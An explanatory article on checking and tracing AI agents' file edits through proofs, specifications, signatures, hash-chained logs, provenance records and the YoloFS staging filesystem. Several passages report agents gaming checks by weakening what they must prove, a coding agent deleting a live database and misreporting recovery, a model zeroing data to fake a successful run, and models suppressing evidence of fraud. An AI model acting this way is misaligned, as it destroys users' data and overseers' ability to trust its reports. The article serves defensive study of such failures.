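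Counting the entries in the actual files is enough to check a single edit. A proof is more useful for a program that will run many times, such as the gate that accepts or rejects an agent's edits. Lorica gives the example of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, whatever the data and the compression setting.

Proofs used to take experts years, but AI has made them much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the proofs are a billion lines long.

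People can trust a proof without reading it if a proof checker has accepted it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again. An edited ledger has no such safeguard unless someone has written down the conditions a correct result must meet.

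#### A proof covers only what someone wrote down

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. The proofs show that, for inputs under 64 MB on a modelled processor and operating system, these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This is valuable for security, since attackers often exploit memory errors. But the proofs don't show that the libraries compute the right results, and a program that turned every 1,240 into 1,420 could meet the same standard.

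*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a property that is too weak. A program should return the largest number in a list, but the requirement is only that the result must not be negative. The verifier therefore accepts a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Similarly, someone could prove that a sorting program preserves the ledger's total even if it made error B every time.

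They also measured how much a "verified" label can leave out. They reproduced another team's system, in which a model writes code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it on a set of small programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, only 5.3% included any statement of what the result should be, and 1.9% tied the result to a definition in the specification. The examples in the system's prompt contained no such statements, so the models were following its format. The verifier still proved other things, such as that the programs would finish running, but a reader who saw only "99.1% verified" could easily conclude that the programs were correct.

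The researchers' own system required every program to be tied to a definition in its specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs in one set of tasks and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may have come from faulty tests or from translating the programs into another language, but weak specifications probably caused many of them.

### Who writes the checks?

Users rarely state everything that must stay true, and programmers can justify writing careful checks only for common file types. For everything else, software can learn rules from past data, or an agent can propose them.

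Dip and colleagues use some learned rules, which can block a result only after they have held many times. They estimate a rule's chance of a false alarm as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of good examples in which the rule held. Suppose the organisation's last ten payments to Alder Ltd were all between 1,100 and 1,300. A rule based on that range would flag the 1,420 in error A, but its estimated false-alarm rate is 1/12, or about 8%, so the harness would only issue a warning. Under their cutoff of 1%, the rule could block a payment after 98 examples. Even then, it would block correct payments if Alder raised its prices above that range.

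Agents can propose rules without that much history. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out general properties a piece of code should have and searches for inputs that break them. It found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas, although the researchers did extensive manual checking before reporting them. An agent could similarly propose that every payment in a ledger must appear exactly once, a rule that a user can review much faster than three files.

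The proposals still need review, because models can make them too strict or too loose. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, includes a case where a model ruled out valid inputs by writing "less than" in a condition that should have allowed equality. A ledger check with that kind of mistake would reject good edits. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into a formal language. The proof checker could process 89.5% of the agent's statements, but only 60.5% meant the same as the originals. In another study it cites, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by models.

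#### Weakening the test

An agent that has to pass a check can sometimes change the check instead of fixing its work. Tolmach and Klaus argue that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. In their example, a model that translates mathematics into a formal language received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 5 × 9 = 45). Its translation required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from that condition, including the false one. A proof of the translated statement would be valid, but it would not reveal the mistake in the original claim.

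AI agents don't always take shortcuts when they can. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to verify the mathematics behind the VEIL system. The company's staff never caught Claude taking shortcuts, and it proved the stronger theorem even when a human mistake or oversight could have let it prove a weaker one. This was only one project, though, and the staff could have missed some shortcuts.

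A check, like an edit contract, is safer if the agent can't loosen it during the edit. If the agent proposes the check, someone should approve it before the agent sees whether its work passes.

Testing the checks on planted errors also helps. VeriContest, one of the benchmarks that Vempaty and colleagues used, tests whether a written requirement rejects outputs known to be wrong. For the ledger, someone could make a copy with 180 moved from one payment to another and run the proposed checks on it. If they all pass, the user knows before the agent starts that none of them would catch error B.

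## What do signatures and tamper-evident logs prove about an edit?

A digital signature proves that a person or program with a particular key approved an exact set of bytes, and that the bytes have not changed since. A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes to the record of past edits, if someone outside the system keeps a copy of the log's latest fingerprint. Neither shows that an edit was correct. If an agent writes 1,420 instead of 1,240 and the harness signs and logs the result, the signature and log only make later changes to the wrong figure detectable.

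They can still be useful without an attacker, because agents sometimes give false accounts of their work and can overwrite the evidence.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in it gives a completely different one. Some files must share a hash because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The simple digit checksum, by contrast, gave the same result for 1,240 and 9,400.

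Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who approved a file. A digital signature adds that:

1. The signer's software creates two matching keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives out.
2. To sign a file, the software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. The result is the signature.
3. A reader computes the file's hash again and uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if the file has changed or if a different private key made the signature.

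Anyone who can check an authentication code has the secret key used to make it, so they could have made the code themselves. A reader with only a public key can check a signature but can't forge one, which makes signatures better evidence in a dispute. Signatures are also fast. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) reports that creating one took about 0.1 milliseconds on ordinary hardware, and checking it took slightly less.

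### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry depends on all the entries before it. Rajagopalan and Rao compute it as

*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ stateᵢ ‖ sequenceᵢ)

Here *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, "state" is what the new entry records, "sequence" is its number, and ‖ means joining the pieces.

Suppose a toy log has one entry for each of the ledger's five payments. Each entry's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the amount and dividing by 97. The first entry has no previous hash, so its hash is the remainder of 1,240 ÷ 97, which is 76. The second is the remainder of (760 + 860) ÷ 97, which is 68. The last column shows the hashes if someone later changes the first amount to 1,420 and recomputes all the hashes.

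| Entry | Amount | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,240 | 76 | 62 |
| 2 | 860 | 68 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 46 | 4 |
| 4 | 900 | 2 | 67 |
| 5 | 500 | 35 | 6 |

If the person changes only the amount, it no longer matches the stored hash of 76. If they replace 76 with 62, the second entry stops matching, and so on down the log. They can make the log consistent again by replacing all five hashes, but it then ends in 6 instead of 35. Anyone who wrote down 35 beforehand can tell that something has changed. (With only 97 possible hashes, it would be easy to find a change that still ended in 35. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to do that.)

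Removing the newest entry takes even less effort. Without the fifth payment, the log ends in 2, as it did before anyone added that payment, and the four remaining entries still form a valid chain. Someone can detect the deletion only if they kept the 35 or know that there were five entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, notes that detecting this kind of removal after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

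This outside witness can be simple. For example, a harness could email the latest hash to the user's colleague at the end of each session. Entries made since the last email could still be altered without detection.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that one entry belongs to a large log. To connect the first of a million entries to the latest hash, an auditor needs data about every entry in between. Even at 32 bytes per entry, that comes to about 32 megabytes.

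A Merkle tree needs much less. For a log of eight entries, a program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two and then one, called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, someone supplies three hashes:

- the hash of entry 4
- the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
- the combined hash of entries 5 to 8

The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final value equals the root. This is an *inclusion proof*. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash, so a log of a million entries (just under 2²⁰) needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, which matches the figure in the documentation of the logging tool Quipu-Log. The auditor doesn't need to see the other entries, which matters if they are confidential.

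Merkle trees can also show that nobody has removed old entries. RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a standard for public logs of website certificates, uses them to prove that a log still contains everything in an earlier version. An auditor who kept only last month's root can therefore check that all of last month's entries are still in the log. The operator must also sign the root, which commits the operator to it, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. An operator who shows the user and the auditor different histories has then signed two contradictory roots.

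A hash chain with a witness would be enough for a bookkeeper with a few dozen edits a day. The tree is worth the extra complexity when the log is long or outsiders have to check parts of it.

### A faithfully preserved error

In the toy log, someone changed the first payment after the harness had recorded it. In error A, the agent writes 1,420 from the start, so the hashes are 62, 25, 4, 67 and 6 from the start, and every check passes. If a bookkeeper notices the mistake and changes the entry to 1,240, the check fails because the correction alters a recorded entry. The right way to fix such a log is to add a new entry, as bookkeepers did when they wrote in ink.

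Errors B and C pass in the same way. For error D, a signature on the *original* ledger helps somewhat, because it can show that the payment for the chairs was already there before the agent opened the file, though not whether the chairs arrived.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) states this limit in a section on how "integrity is not semantic correctness". Its system handles actions that pass through several programs before taking effect. Suppose a company approves a payment to a merchant identified by a short name, and another program looks up the merchant's bank account. If that program enters an attacker's account and signs the result, the signature is valid, but it doesn't show that the program had the authority to choose an account or that the account belongs to the merchant. CONTINUITY therefore also requires a signed statement from a trusted directory that links the name to the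 account.

In simulated tests without a language model, CONTINUITY let through none of 2,560 harmful actions, while the best incomplete set of checks let through 65.6%. But CONTINUITY relies on trusted programs to supply correct facts. In the paper's finance example, a trusted validator reads an amount from an invoice and issues a credential for it if the amount is no more than 200.00. If the validator misread 124.00 as 142.00, the wrong amount would still be under the limit and get a valid credential. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that the system can then "faithfully preserve and enforce an incorrect conclusion".

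### Four guarantees and what they assume

*Authenticated Workflows* combines signatures, hash chains and access rules in a system for companies that run many agents. Each request to a tool or data source carries a signature and the identifier of the policy that governs it. The receiver checks the signature, then checks that nobody has swapped the policy, and then checks whether the policy allows the request. Rajagopalan and Rao offer four guarantees:

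- **Authenticity.** Every accepted request is tied to a particular key and a particular operation.
- **Policy binding.** Nobody can substitute a looser policy without invalidating the signature.
- **Tamper evidence.** Changes to a request, its policy or the session's history are detectable.
- **Non-repudiation.** The signer can't later deny an operation that appears in the log.

The guarantees from signatures and tamper-evident logs rest on three assumptions. Attackers must be unable to forge signatures without the private key. The central services that store keys, policies and logs must be trustworthy. The checking code must run correctly and be impossible to bypass.

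The last assumption is hard to meet when agents edit files. An agent that can write to the ledger with an unchecked shell command can do so without leaving a signed request, so the system would have to cover the shell too.

Non-repudiation is also limited, because the paper's threat model includes attackers who steal a component's private key. Policies still restrict what an attacker can do with the key, but the attacker's requests would appear in the log as the component's. New keys for each session reduce the damage but don't prevent this misattribution.

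The system caught every violation in 174 test cases and raised no false alarms. It does not count Error A as a violation, because the agent has a valid key and permission to write to the ledger, so its request to write 1,420 passes. A policy can limit the values in a request, but a limit on this payment would have the same drawbacks as the learned range for Alder Ltd. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a record can also have a valid signature from an agent and still violate policy.

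### Whose key signs the edit?

A signature identifies a key, so its value as evidence depends on who or what could have used that key.

| Key | What a valid signature shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Something with access to the user's key signed the edit | The user may never have seen it |
| The agent's | The edit came from that agent's account | A person or company still has to answer for it |
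| The harness's | The edit went through that harness, and through its checks if it has any | Whoever runs the harness can change it |

#### The user's key

Git records an author's name with each commit (a saved set of changes). The name is ordinary text from a settings file, and anyone can enter any name. An agent on a programmer's machine normally uses the programmer's settings, so its commits can appear under the programmer's name. If the programmer has also turned on automatic signing and the key is unlocked, Git signs the agent's commits with the programmer's key. A colleague who later sees the programmer's name and a valid signature will probably assume that the programmer at least read the change.

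This weakens accountability. The programmer may get the blame for an edit they never saw. They can also disown an edit they did make by saying that the agent made it, and the signature would not disprove this. Some hardware keys require a touch for every signature, which stops an agent from signing unnoticed, but frequent requests would bring back approval fatigue.

#### The agent's own key

Rajagopalan and Rao give every agent and tool its own key and attach the user's identity to each request. Their log can then record "Alice via Claude accessed file", which separates what Alice did herself from what an agent did for her.

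An agent can't pay damages or lose its job, though, so the signing key has to be traceable to someone who can. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, reports that a parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks their agents carry out. In the United States, according to Fortune (2026), a Senate bill from July 2026 would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records. It would also have NIST identify or develop ways to verify that the user delegated the authority.

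The agent shouldn't be able to read its own signing key. If the key is in a file that shell commands can open, the agent can sign an edit that the harness has refused, and the signature will look like any other.

#### The harness's key

A harness can make its signature more informative by keeping the key away from the model and signing only edits that pass its checks. If the harness includes a gate that compares every ledger entry before and after an edit, a valid signature is good evidence that the comparison ran and found no differences, though this depends on how reliable the gate is.

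Readers have to trust whoever runs the harness, because that person could modify it to sign anything. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes *remote attestation*, in which special hardware lets an outsider confirm that it is running the expected program. If the signing key exists only inside that hardware, a signature can be tied to one version of the harness. That version may still have bugs, and the setup is more complex than most office ledgers justify.

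Two signatures can also help locate a mistake. Rajagopalan and Rao have the caller sign each request and the tool sign each result. If the agent's request contains 1,240 and the tool's result contains 1,420, the tool made the error. If both contain 1,420, the wrong figure came from the agent.

The harness's key is probably the best default for signing ordinary edits, with the agent and the user named separately in the signed record. If users reserve their own keys for changes they have read, a signature from a user's key will still mean that the user read the change.

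### Approval that lapses when the file changes

A harness can tie a person's approval to a hash, much as REVGUARD ties a save to its preview. Amazon's harness in *L3M* does this for Makefiles, which hold instructions for building software. An agent may edit a Makefile, but only a person can approve it, by running the "bless" command. The command hashes the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls, and stores the approval where no agent session can write. The harness runs the approved Makefile only while the hashed files stay the same, and the model can't add arguments.

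The approval covers only the files that were hashed. A Makefile usually compiles source code, and the agent could change that code without touching the Makefile or its scripts. A hash shows which bytes a person approved but not whether the person read them. The evidence may be weaker if the agent's own software recorded the approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example where such a record shows only that something happened in an interface under a certain account.

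In the ledger example, suppose the user approves the sorted files without noticing the 1,420. If the agent later finds its mistake and restores 1,240, the correction cancels the approval. This is the right outcome because a program that compares hashes can't tell a correction from a new error, but the drawback is that frequently changed files need many approvals. The paper states what its proofs leave open, including that "nothing says a patch is correct".

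### Signed commits and software supply chains

Programmers already use most of these tools. Each Git commit contains a hash covering all the files in the project, along with the hash of the previous commit, so a project's history is a hash chain. A signature on the latest commit therefore also covers every commit that led up to it.

Git also lets people rewrite history, for example by amending an old commit and forcing the new version onto the server. The rewritten commits get different hashes, so colleagues who have copies of the old ones can see the difference and serve as informal outside witnesses. Someone who sees only the server finds an ordinary, consistent history.

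Three projects extend this from source code to the finished program, mainly to stop attackers from slipping something in along the way.

**in-toto** records the steps between source code and product. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and the keys authorized for each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files, and a verifier checks that the records match the plan. The plan can also limit which files a step may create, modify or delete. Zheng and Yang compare CONTINUITY to in-toto because both authenticate each change along the way as well as the final result.

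**SLSA** defines levels of assurance for how a program was built. The first level requires a record of the build. The second requires a hosted build service to produce and sign that record. The third also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of its users' build steps.

**Sigstore** lets people sign without managing long-lived keys. It issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and is tied to an identity, such as an email account or an automated workflow. It also records signatures in a public log based on a Merkle tree.

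All three have fairly direct uses for agents. SLSA's third level is a good model for a harness that keeps its key away from the agent. With Sigstore, an agent can sign as its own workflow. If it uses a person's login instead, the certificate names that person, which brings back the problem of signing with the user's key. An in-toto plan could let a sorting step create three new files and forbid it from modifying the original ledger. None of them would detect a wrong digit in one of the new files, because they check where a file came from and not what it means.

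### Records when nobody is attacking

Signatures and logs were built to resist attackers, but an agent can leave a misleading record without an attacker, as some agents in Zhong and colleagues' collection did. todaq's *When The Transaction Becomes The Record* recounts how a Replit coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 and told the user that recovery was impossible. Some false records look more deliberate. Anthropic describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, replaced data the experiment depended on with zeros, and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when asked directly. *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026) reports an experiment in which most of 16 models suppressed evidence of fraud and harm.

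A harness can also leave tool calls out of its records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, then left both the reply and the rejection out of the saved record. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Such gaps were much rarer overall. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

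#### Why a seal is not enough

Signing those records wouldn't have filled the gaps. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to another harness and then made it write false records, leaving out a model reply in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records still passed the hash chain check. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

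Careful reading didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another model caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people caught 37% of the altered copies.

Comparing the record with a second one worked far better. The researchers' test environment kept its own log of the programs that ran and the messages between the harness and the model. Anything in this log that was missing from the harness's record was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was an invention. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers had made the alterations themselves, so real faults might be harder to find, but the comparison also found the SWE-agent gaps, which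 were real.

An organisation may already have a second record without having planned one. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an agent's log lists three emails while the company's mail gateway shows four. A database or file server can provide a similar record of edits. In error A, an independent log would show that the agent received 1,240 and sent back 1,420. The log wouldn't flag the error, but anyone who later questioned the figure could use it to establish where the figure changed.

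#### Protecting the version before the edit

Comparing the new files with the original ledger works only if the original is intact. An agent that overwrites the ledger and then compares its files with the overwritten copy will find no differences. A hash of the ledger, taken before the session and stored out of the agent's reach, shows whether the copy used for the comparison matches the original. The hash can't restore the old contents, so someone also has to keep a copy of the original file.

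Later audits also need evidence that the agent couldn't alter. In *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, Nordqvist (2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden. The model predicts that infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent it considers only if, among other conditions, evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it. *HANSARD* (2026) argues that after-the-fact accountability is weak because "the record is produced by the suspects". *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) similarly finds, using a formal model, that an internal audit that relies on the provider's own logs and on the same family of models as the agent can, in the worst case, find nothing.

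A drawback of stronger records is that they keep more data for longer, and some of it may be personal. *Who Audits Whom* recommends making only the most important records tamper-evident, rather than everything an agent does. For the organisation with the ledger, that might mean sending the treasurer a hash of the file before each session and keeping an untouched copy, but not doing the same for the agent's drafts and meeting notes.

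## How can a bad edit be traced and undone?

People can trace a bad edit if the system has kept earlier versions of the file and a record of what produced each one. They can usually undo it by restoring the earlier content, unless someone has already acted on the error. If the organisation has paid Alder Ltd 1,420 instead of 1,240, correcting the ledger doesn't recover the overpayment.

### What to record about each edit

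A *provenance record* describes what produced a change. The table shows an invented record that a harness might write after the agent sorts the ledger and makes error A.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Bookkeeping agent, acting for the treasurer | What made the change, and who has to answer for it? |
| Model and harness | Model M 3.1, harness 2.4 | Which other edits came from the same versions and need checking? |
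| Time | 4 December 2026, 14:02 | Who could have used the files since then? |
| Instruction | "Sort the payments into one file per category" | Did anyone ask for this change? |
| Inputs read | ledger.csv, version 17 | Was the wrong value already in the source? |
| Before | ledger.csv, version 17; no category files | What should people compare with or restore? |
| After | Version 1 of supplies.csv, events.csv and equipment.csv | Which files might contain the error? |
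| Checks run | Every line has a payee and an amount: passed | Why did nothing catch the error? |
| Approver | The treasurer, who saw a list of the new files | What did the person see before approving? |

This record doesn't show that 1,420 is wrong. But if Alder Ltd queries the figure, someone can use the record to find version 17 of the ledger, which has 1,240, so the error must have happened during the sorting. The record also shows that only a format check ran and that the treasurer never saw the amounts.

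The harness should fill in these fields, because a model can get even simple facts such as a version number wrong. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is even weaker evidence. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent that had ignored an instruction wrote that it tends to concentrate on the problem and "skip the step of checking the rules". That may be true, but the model generated the explanation afterwards, and it doesn't establish what the agent did. If the agent attributed the 1,420 to a scan that was hard to read, the list of inputs would show that it had read a text file and no scan. An explanation can still suggest where to look, so a harness could save it in a separate field, marked as the model's own statement.

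### Formats for provenance records

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the main standards body for the web, provides a general vocabulary for such records. It has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as one version of a file. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as sorting the payments. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. Relations connect them, and most of the ledger record fits into five:

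- `used(sorting, ledger-17)`: the sorting read version 17 of the ledger.
- `wasGeneratedBy(supplies-1, sorting)`: the sorting produced the supplies file.
- `wasDerivedFrom(supplies-1, ledger-17)`: the contents of the supplies file came from the ledger.
- `wasAssociatedWith(sorting, ai-agent, instruction)`: the AI agent did the sorting, with the user's instruction as its plan.
- `actedOnBehalfOf(ai-agent, treasurer)`: the AI agent worked for the treasurer, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

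PROV has no special relation for checks, but it can represent a check as another activity that uses the new file and generates a result. It can also describe where the provenance record itself came from, which helps if some of its statements came from the harness and others from the model.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a more specific format for images, video, audio and documents. Its signed record, called a manifest, is stored inside the file or next to it. C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* gives the example of a newspaper editor who crops a photo and applies a vignette. The new photo's manifest starts with an "opened" action that points to the original as its parent, then lists the two edits.

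C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how to record the software, model, time and prompt used for an AI edit, and how to mark the region that changed. An example in the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), marks only cells A5 to A10 of a spreadsheet. A program could find unintended edits by comparing the new spreadsheet with its parent and reporting any difference outside the marked cells.

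However, the marked region depends on what the editing software declares, and software that can't determine the region may leave it out. A wrong figure inside the region would also go unnoticed. C2PA's *Content Credentials* limits the format to checking whether the statements are well formed, belong to the file and haven't been tampered with, not whether the provenance is "good" or "bad".

#### Which lines did an agent write?

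Programmers can use `git blame` to see which commit last changed a line. It doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the change, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from January, adds that information. Each record names a file and ranges of lines, and can label their author as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also include the model's identifier, the commit, and a link to the conversation that produced the code. To trace a line, a programmer uses `git blame` to find the commit, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line.

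The format requires little of this. A valid record can consist of an identifier, a time, the format's version number, and a file with a range of lines, without naming the model or the instruction. The format has no dedicated fields for inputs, checks or an approver, although developers can add their own. It also handles deletions poorly, because a line range refers to positions in the saved version, where deleted lines no longer appear.

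Git AI, a tool that stores similar records alongside a project's Git history, relies on agents to report which lines they wrote. This is probably better than guessing from code style, but a report can be incomplete. For code that an agent writes through a script, Cursor suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs, which doesn't depend on the agent's report.

*draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a format that combines file attribution with a record of the whole session, including messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning. For the ledger, the tool calls would be most useful because they would show where the figure changed.

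### Finding the first bad version

Suppose the organisation keeps all its payments in one ledger, and an agent has edited it 20 times since someone last checked it. The system saved a version after each edit. Version 20 has the wrong amount for Alder Ltd, so the error entered in one of the 20 edits. Testing the versions in order could take 19 tests, but halving the range each time takes at most five. Here the error entered in version 14:

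| Test | Version tested | Amount for Alder Ltd | Where the error could have entered |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,240 | Versions 11 to 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 1,420 | Versions 11 to 15 |
| 3 | 12 | 1,240 | Versions 13 to 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,240 | Version 14 or 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 1,420 | Version 14 |

Five yes-or-no tests can distinguish up to 2⁵ = 32 possibilities, so they are enough for 20. A thousand versions would need only ten tests.

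Git's `git bisect` command helps find the commit that introduced a bad edit, and it can run automatically if the user supplies a program that checks each version. In *Fighting regressions with git bisect*, Couder (2009) presents it as a way to find the commit that broke something that used to work. According to Git's manual, it can find the commit that changed any property of a project, which could include one payment in a ledger.

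For a ledger this small, a program could read all 20 versions. Halving saves more time when each test is slow, for example, if a person has to compare the file with paper invoices.

#### When halving doesn't work

Halving relies on the check failing in every version after the error first appears. Suppose Alder Ltd's amount was also wrong in versions 6 to 9, and someone corrected it in version 10 before the error returned in version 14. The five tests would give the same results as before, correctly identifying version 14 but missing the earlier error, so nobody would know to look for a report based on version 8. If the check is quick, it is safer to run it on every version.

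A later edit can also hide the error from the check. Suppose the check is that the payments add up to 5,000. Version 14 fails because they add up to 5,180. In version 16, the agent lowers Birch & Co's payment from 860 to 680, which brings the total back to 5,000. Version 20 therefore passes, so a search for the first failure has no failing version to start from. A check on individual payments would find both errors.

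If there is no check, someone has to define what counts as bad. This is easy once Alder Ltd complains, because a program can look for that one amount. If people only suspect that something is wrong, they can compare each version with the one before it and ask whether the recorded instruction called for the differences. That takes 20 comparisons, which halving can't reduce.

An unreliable check can send the search to the wrong half. If an AI judge is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all five answers are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. So someone should look at what changed between versions 13 and 14 before blaming version 14.

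Some versions may be impossible to test, perhaps because the agent saved the ledger halfway through reorganising it. Git's bisect command can skip these, but if the error entered next to a skipped version, the search may only narrow the source to two or more versions. The search also can't isolate a change within a version, so if the agent saved only after an hour of work, that version could contain hundreds of changes.

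### Tracing the damage forward

Finding the bad edit doesn't show who used the file afterwards. The treasurer may have taken figures from version 14 for a budget report, and someone else may have copied the report's figures into a grant application.

With PROV records, a program can start from the bad version and find every activity that used it. It then lists the files those activities generated, finds the activities that used those files, and continues until it finds no more. It also has to repeat this search from each later version that still contained the error.

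This gives a list of files that might be wrong. W3C warns that an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second being derived from the first. For example, a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, an agent may read the whole ledger but write a report that mentions only the Events total, which error A doesn't affect. It is hard to tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its output, so every file on the list needs checking.

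Searching those files for "1,420" would miss some of the damage. Error A raises the Supplies total from 2,100 to 2,280 and the overall total from 5,000 to 5,180, so a report that contains only totals would be wrong even though 1,420 doesn't appear in it. Error B leaves both totals unchanged, so the same report would be correct even though it came from a bad ledger.

If an ordinary program produced the report, someone can run it again on the corrected ledger and compare the results. If an agent wrote the report, the wording will probably differ each time, so it is better to compare only the figures.

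The trace can only find uses of the total that were recorded. If the treasurer read it out at a meeting or typed it into a private email, no program will find that use. The time of the edit at least shows which meetings and emails to ask about.

### Undoing one edit

Restoring version 13 would remove the error, but it would also discard the good edits in versions 15 to 20. Reversing only the change in version 14 is usually better. Anything that depends on the wrong figure also needs correcting. If the agent used that figure to calculate a total of 5,180 in version 17, restoring the payment to 1,240 leaves the total wrong.

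Git's revert command can reverse a single commit by adding a new one, without removing the old commit from the history. Git is nevertheless an incomplete safety net for agents, as Zhong and colleagues explain:

- Users tell Git to ignore certain files, often sensitive or very large ones, and it keeps no versions of those.
- Git doesn't track files outside the project's repository, such as personal documents and system settings, although agents can damage those too.
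- Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder named `.git`, which an agent can delete or overwrite.

Git also saves nothing until someone commits, so an agent can destroy a morning's uncommitted work. A copy of the history on a server that the agent can't change would protect the commits, but not ignored files or files outside the repository. Extending Git to every file an agent can reach would be slow, because Git would have to scan them all for changes and store a copy of each new version.

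### How YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues presented YoloFS at the operating systems conference SOSP 2026. It is a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's real files. Because it handles every file operation, it also covers shell commands, ignored files and files outside the project.

YoloFS holds the agent's changes in staging. When the agent first modifies an existing file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and modifies the copy. A map in memory links each path to the staged copy, to the original, or to nothing if the agent has deleted the file. The agent sees its own changes while the real files stay as they were. Renaming a file changes only the map, so YoloFS can rename a large file without copying it.

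By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, modified, renamed or deleted. The snapshot is a marker in a journal of changes, not a copy of all the files. If the agent modifies a staged file again, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the old one. This gives people a much finer set of versions to search than one save per session.

If a command does something unexpected, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS rebuilds the map from the journal and keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what happened.

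Staging can't undo a command reading a secret such as a password. YoloFS therefore lets users set access rules, and it can pause a command that tries to open a file or folder and ask the user for permission. The request shows the file and the operation instead of a long script. The user can decide just for that request or set a rule for future ones, and YoloFS denies access if the user doesn't answer in time.

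Only the user can commit the staged changes to the real files. YoloFS blocks the agent's processes from committing changes, editing the rules or approving their own requests.

The journal is an incomplete provenance record. It covers changes to files, but it lists an attempt to open a file only if YoloFS asked the user about the attempt or refused it, so it can't show everything the agent read. YoloFS also doesn't cover changes an agent makes elsewhere, such as in an online database.

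#### Results with hidden side effects

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage. One command meant to tidy the code's formatting, for example, also deleted documentation. In some tasks the agent could have found the problem by reading a short script, while in others the harmful code was in a program without readable source code. The researchers didn't tell the agents to look for damage.

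| Harness | Outcome in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | The agent undid the damage in 8; in the other 3 it stayed in staging |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; the agent asked the user in 1 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10; the agent asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini | Damage in 9; the command didn't run in 2 |
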